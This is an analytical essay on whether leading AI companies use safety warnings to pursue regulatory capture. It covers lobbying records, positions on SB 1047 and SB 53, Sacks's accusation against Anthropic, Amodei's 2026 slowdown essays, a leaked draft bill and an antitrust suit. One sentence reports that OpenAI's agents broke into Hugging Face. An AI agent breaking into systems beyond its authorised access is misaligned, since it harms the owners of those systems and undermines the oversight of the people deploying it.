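In 1971 the economist George Stigler described regulatory capture as a result of incentives that does not require corruption. A rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a few companies, while each member of the public has too little at stake to fight over it. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) applies this to the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States. The agency's staff rubber-stamped inspection reports, and the Obama administration eventually abolished it. The drilling companies benefited from weak enforcement, whereas critics of AI licensing usually fear rules that are too strict for newcomers.

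*AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) argues that AI safety regulation has enormous potential for capture. It describes the harms and injustices that could follow when powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves, and criticises several proposed remedies. The article gives a reason to design a licence carefully, but it doesn't measure whether capture has happened, so it can't establish that any particular AI law is captured.

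Wei and colleagues define capture more narrowly, requiring both that industry influenced the policy and that the policy harms the public interest. On this definition, a licence that made OpenAI richer but prevented a catastrophe at a reasonable cost would not be capture.

They interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and most interviewees didn't think American policy had been captured so far. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others.

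One interviewee thought AI companies hadn't yet succeeded commercially and so weren't yet trying to use regulation to protect their markets. That reason is now out of date, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has reported two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Researchers would need to repeat the interviews to find out whether the companies' aims have also changed.

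In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter touch. Companies use such arguments to resist regulation, so the findings fit the fears of Wei's interviewees better than they fit the second claim. But news coverage is an uneven sample of lobbying, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

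The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls AI safety advocates the "Baptists" in an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists are the churches that supported Prohibition for moral reasons, and the bootleggers are the ones in Andreessen's comparison. In such an alliance, the people giving the warnings can be sincere even if others gain from the law they want.

### What the companies asked for and what they fought

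Altman asked for licences in 2023, and in May of that year Microsoft also proposed them, for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Both requests fit the second claim. But in September 2022, OpenAI had told European officials, in a paper that *Time* later published, that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. Wei and colleagues also observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

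Their positions on specific laws are more informative than general statements, because a specific law has a cost that the company can calculate.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal controls, 2023 | Asked for licensing | Asked for mandatory testing and auditing | Google preferred to rely on existing agencies |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Both opposed it |
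| SB 53, 2025 | Lobbied against the original bill | Endorsed it | Meta called the signed law a positive step |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | Asked for it in 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules in 2025, then drafted a bill with pre-emption in 2026 | Google asked for it in 2025 |

If the leading companies had spread fear of extinction to obtain strict rules, they should have welcomed SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models. Three of the four companies in the table opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and they adopted much of that change. By 2025 Altman had also turned against prior approval, which weakens the possible reply that the companies wanted a federal licence rather than a state law.

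This record is fairly strong evidence that most of the leading companies haven't been working steadily towards licensing, but much weaker evidence that their warnings are free of self-interest. A company might describe its product as dangerously powerful to attract investors, as Marcus suspects, and still oppose every rule that the description would justify.

Lobbying spending records are limited evidence here because lobbyists have to disclose the subjects and bills they worked on, but not which side they took. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024.

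Campaign spending shows more clearly what AI companies and their backers want. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. These donors were paying for opposite results, so it is hard to say that established AI companies share a single strategy.

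### David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

The best-known version of the second claim came from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being afraid of the technology the company was building.

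Amodei answered a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the law would bind Anthropic and exempt nearly all start-ups. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that harming them would make no sense.

This is a good answer on SB 53's direct costs to start-ups, but it doesn't settle the question of motive. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so a duty to publish one added little work for it and might have added more for a less prepared competitor. But the competitors above the revenue threshold were other very large companies, so this isn't the harm to start-ups that Sacks alleged. People who accuse others of capture can have interests too. Sacks came to the White House from technology investing, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity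 of companies whose accusations seem self-serving.

### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei criticised "doomerism" and people who had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Eight months later he called for a slowdown, giving two reasons for the change in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

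The essay proposes three steps, none of them a licence. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not anyone else followed.

A slowdown that applies equally to everyone can keep the leader ahead for longer. Suppose a competitor is ten points behind on some test and gains one point a month on the leader. It would catch up in ten months, or in twenty if both companies worked at half speed. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

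The change of position fits both explanations. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Anthropic was also well behind OpenAI in 2023, and by September 2026 it was ahead. An observer could tell the explanations apart only if Anthropic accepted a disadvantage that its competitors didn't share, or kept its commitments after losing the lead.

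A leaked draft bill made the charge of self-interest more plausible, but the self-interest it suggests has little to do with licensing. In October, Politico obtained the bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

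The draft bill would leave the burden of proof on the government, which is nearly the opposite of licensing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The bill would also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it might have blocked the freeze that the four nonprofits asked for a month later.

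An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's policies sensible and said the company had been advocating them since June. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress that month not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Many safety advocates thought the draft bill fell far short of that standard. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to revise it. Amodei later said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

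Hashim believes that Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it. That explanation fits the draft better than a plan to exclude start-ups does, because the draft would also make it harder to block a start-up's model. If Congress passed such a bill and it left the public less safe, that would be the weak regulation that most of Wei's interviewees feared.

Amodei's next proposals were stricter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, recommends legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also wrote that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei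 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and announces that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A setback that competitors do not share helps to distinguish the two explanations. But this one is fairly small, and a reputation for caution has some commercial value to a company about to sell shares.

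### The antitrust suit over the slowdown

Six days after the first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they allege an illegal agreement based largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed its proposals. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement by senior employees about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

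The plaintiffs object to rival companies making agreements among themselves. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between these companies controlled its safety. People can therefore use an extinction warning to argue for more competition as well as for less.

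The case is at an early stage, and the companies had not commented by the day after the filing. They would probably argue first that there was no agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than similar behaviour and a bare assertion of conspiracy. Publicly praising a rival's essay is some evidence of agreement, but it isn't a promise to train models more slowly. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result.

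A defence based on safety would be harder. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. A court following this case closely might also refuse to weigh the danger of extinction. Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them.

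The case also suggests a motive for wanting regulation other than excluding start-ups. A company that believes AI is moving too fast may be unwilling to slow down alone and legally unable to agree with its rivals to slow down together. A law that bound all of them would solve both problems. A company with this motive would probably support rules on the largest developers and have little interest in rules on small ones. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and Amodei's second essay roughly fit this pattern.

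Even if someone proved the second claim, asking for licensing would probably not break antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to get laws passed that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid this, even if the railroads' only purpose was to destroy their competitors.

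Legislators therefore have to prevent capture when they write the law. They can exempt small developers, set a deadline for decisions, publish the required tests, and let the regulator choose evaluators and pay them from a common fund. Start-ups that depend on open models would need separate protection, such as a rule that restricts open release only when tests show a specific danger. The leading companies' reactions would be useful evidence of their motives, because each of these clauses would remove an advantage that licensing might otherwise give them.
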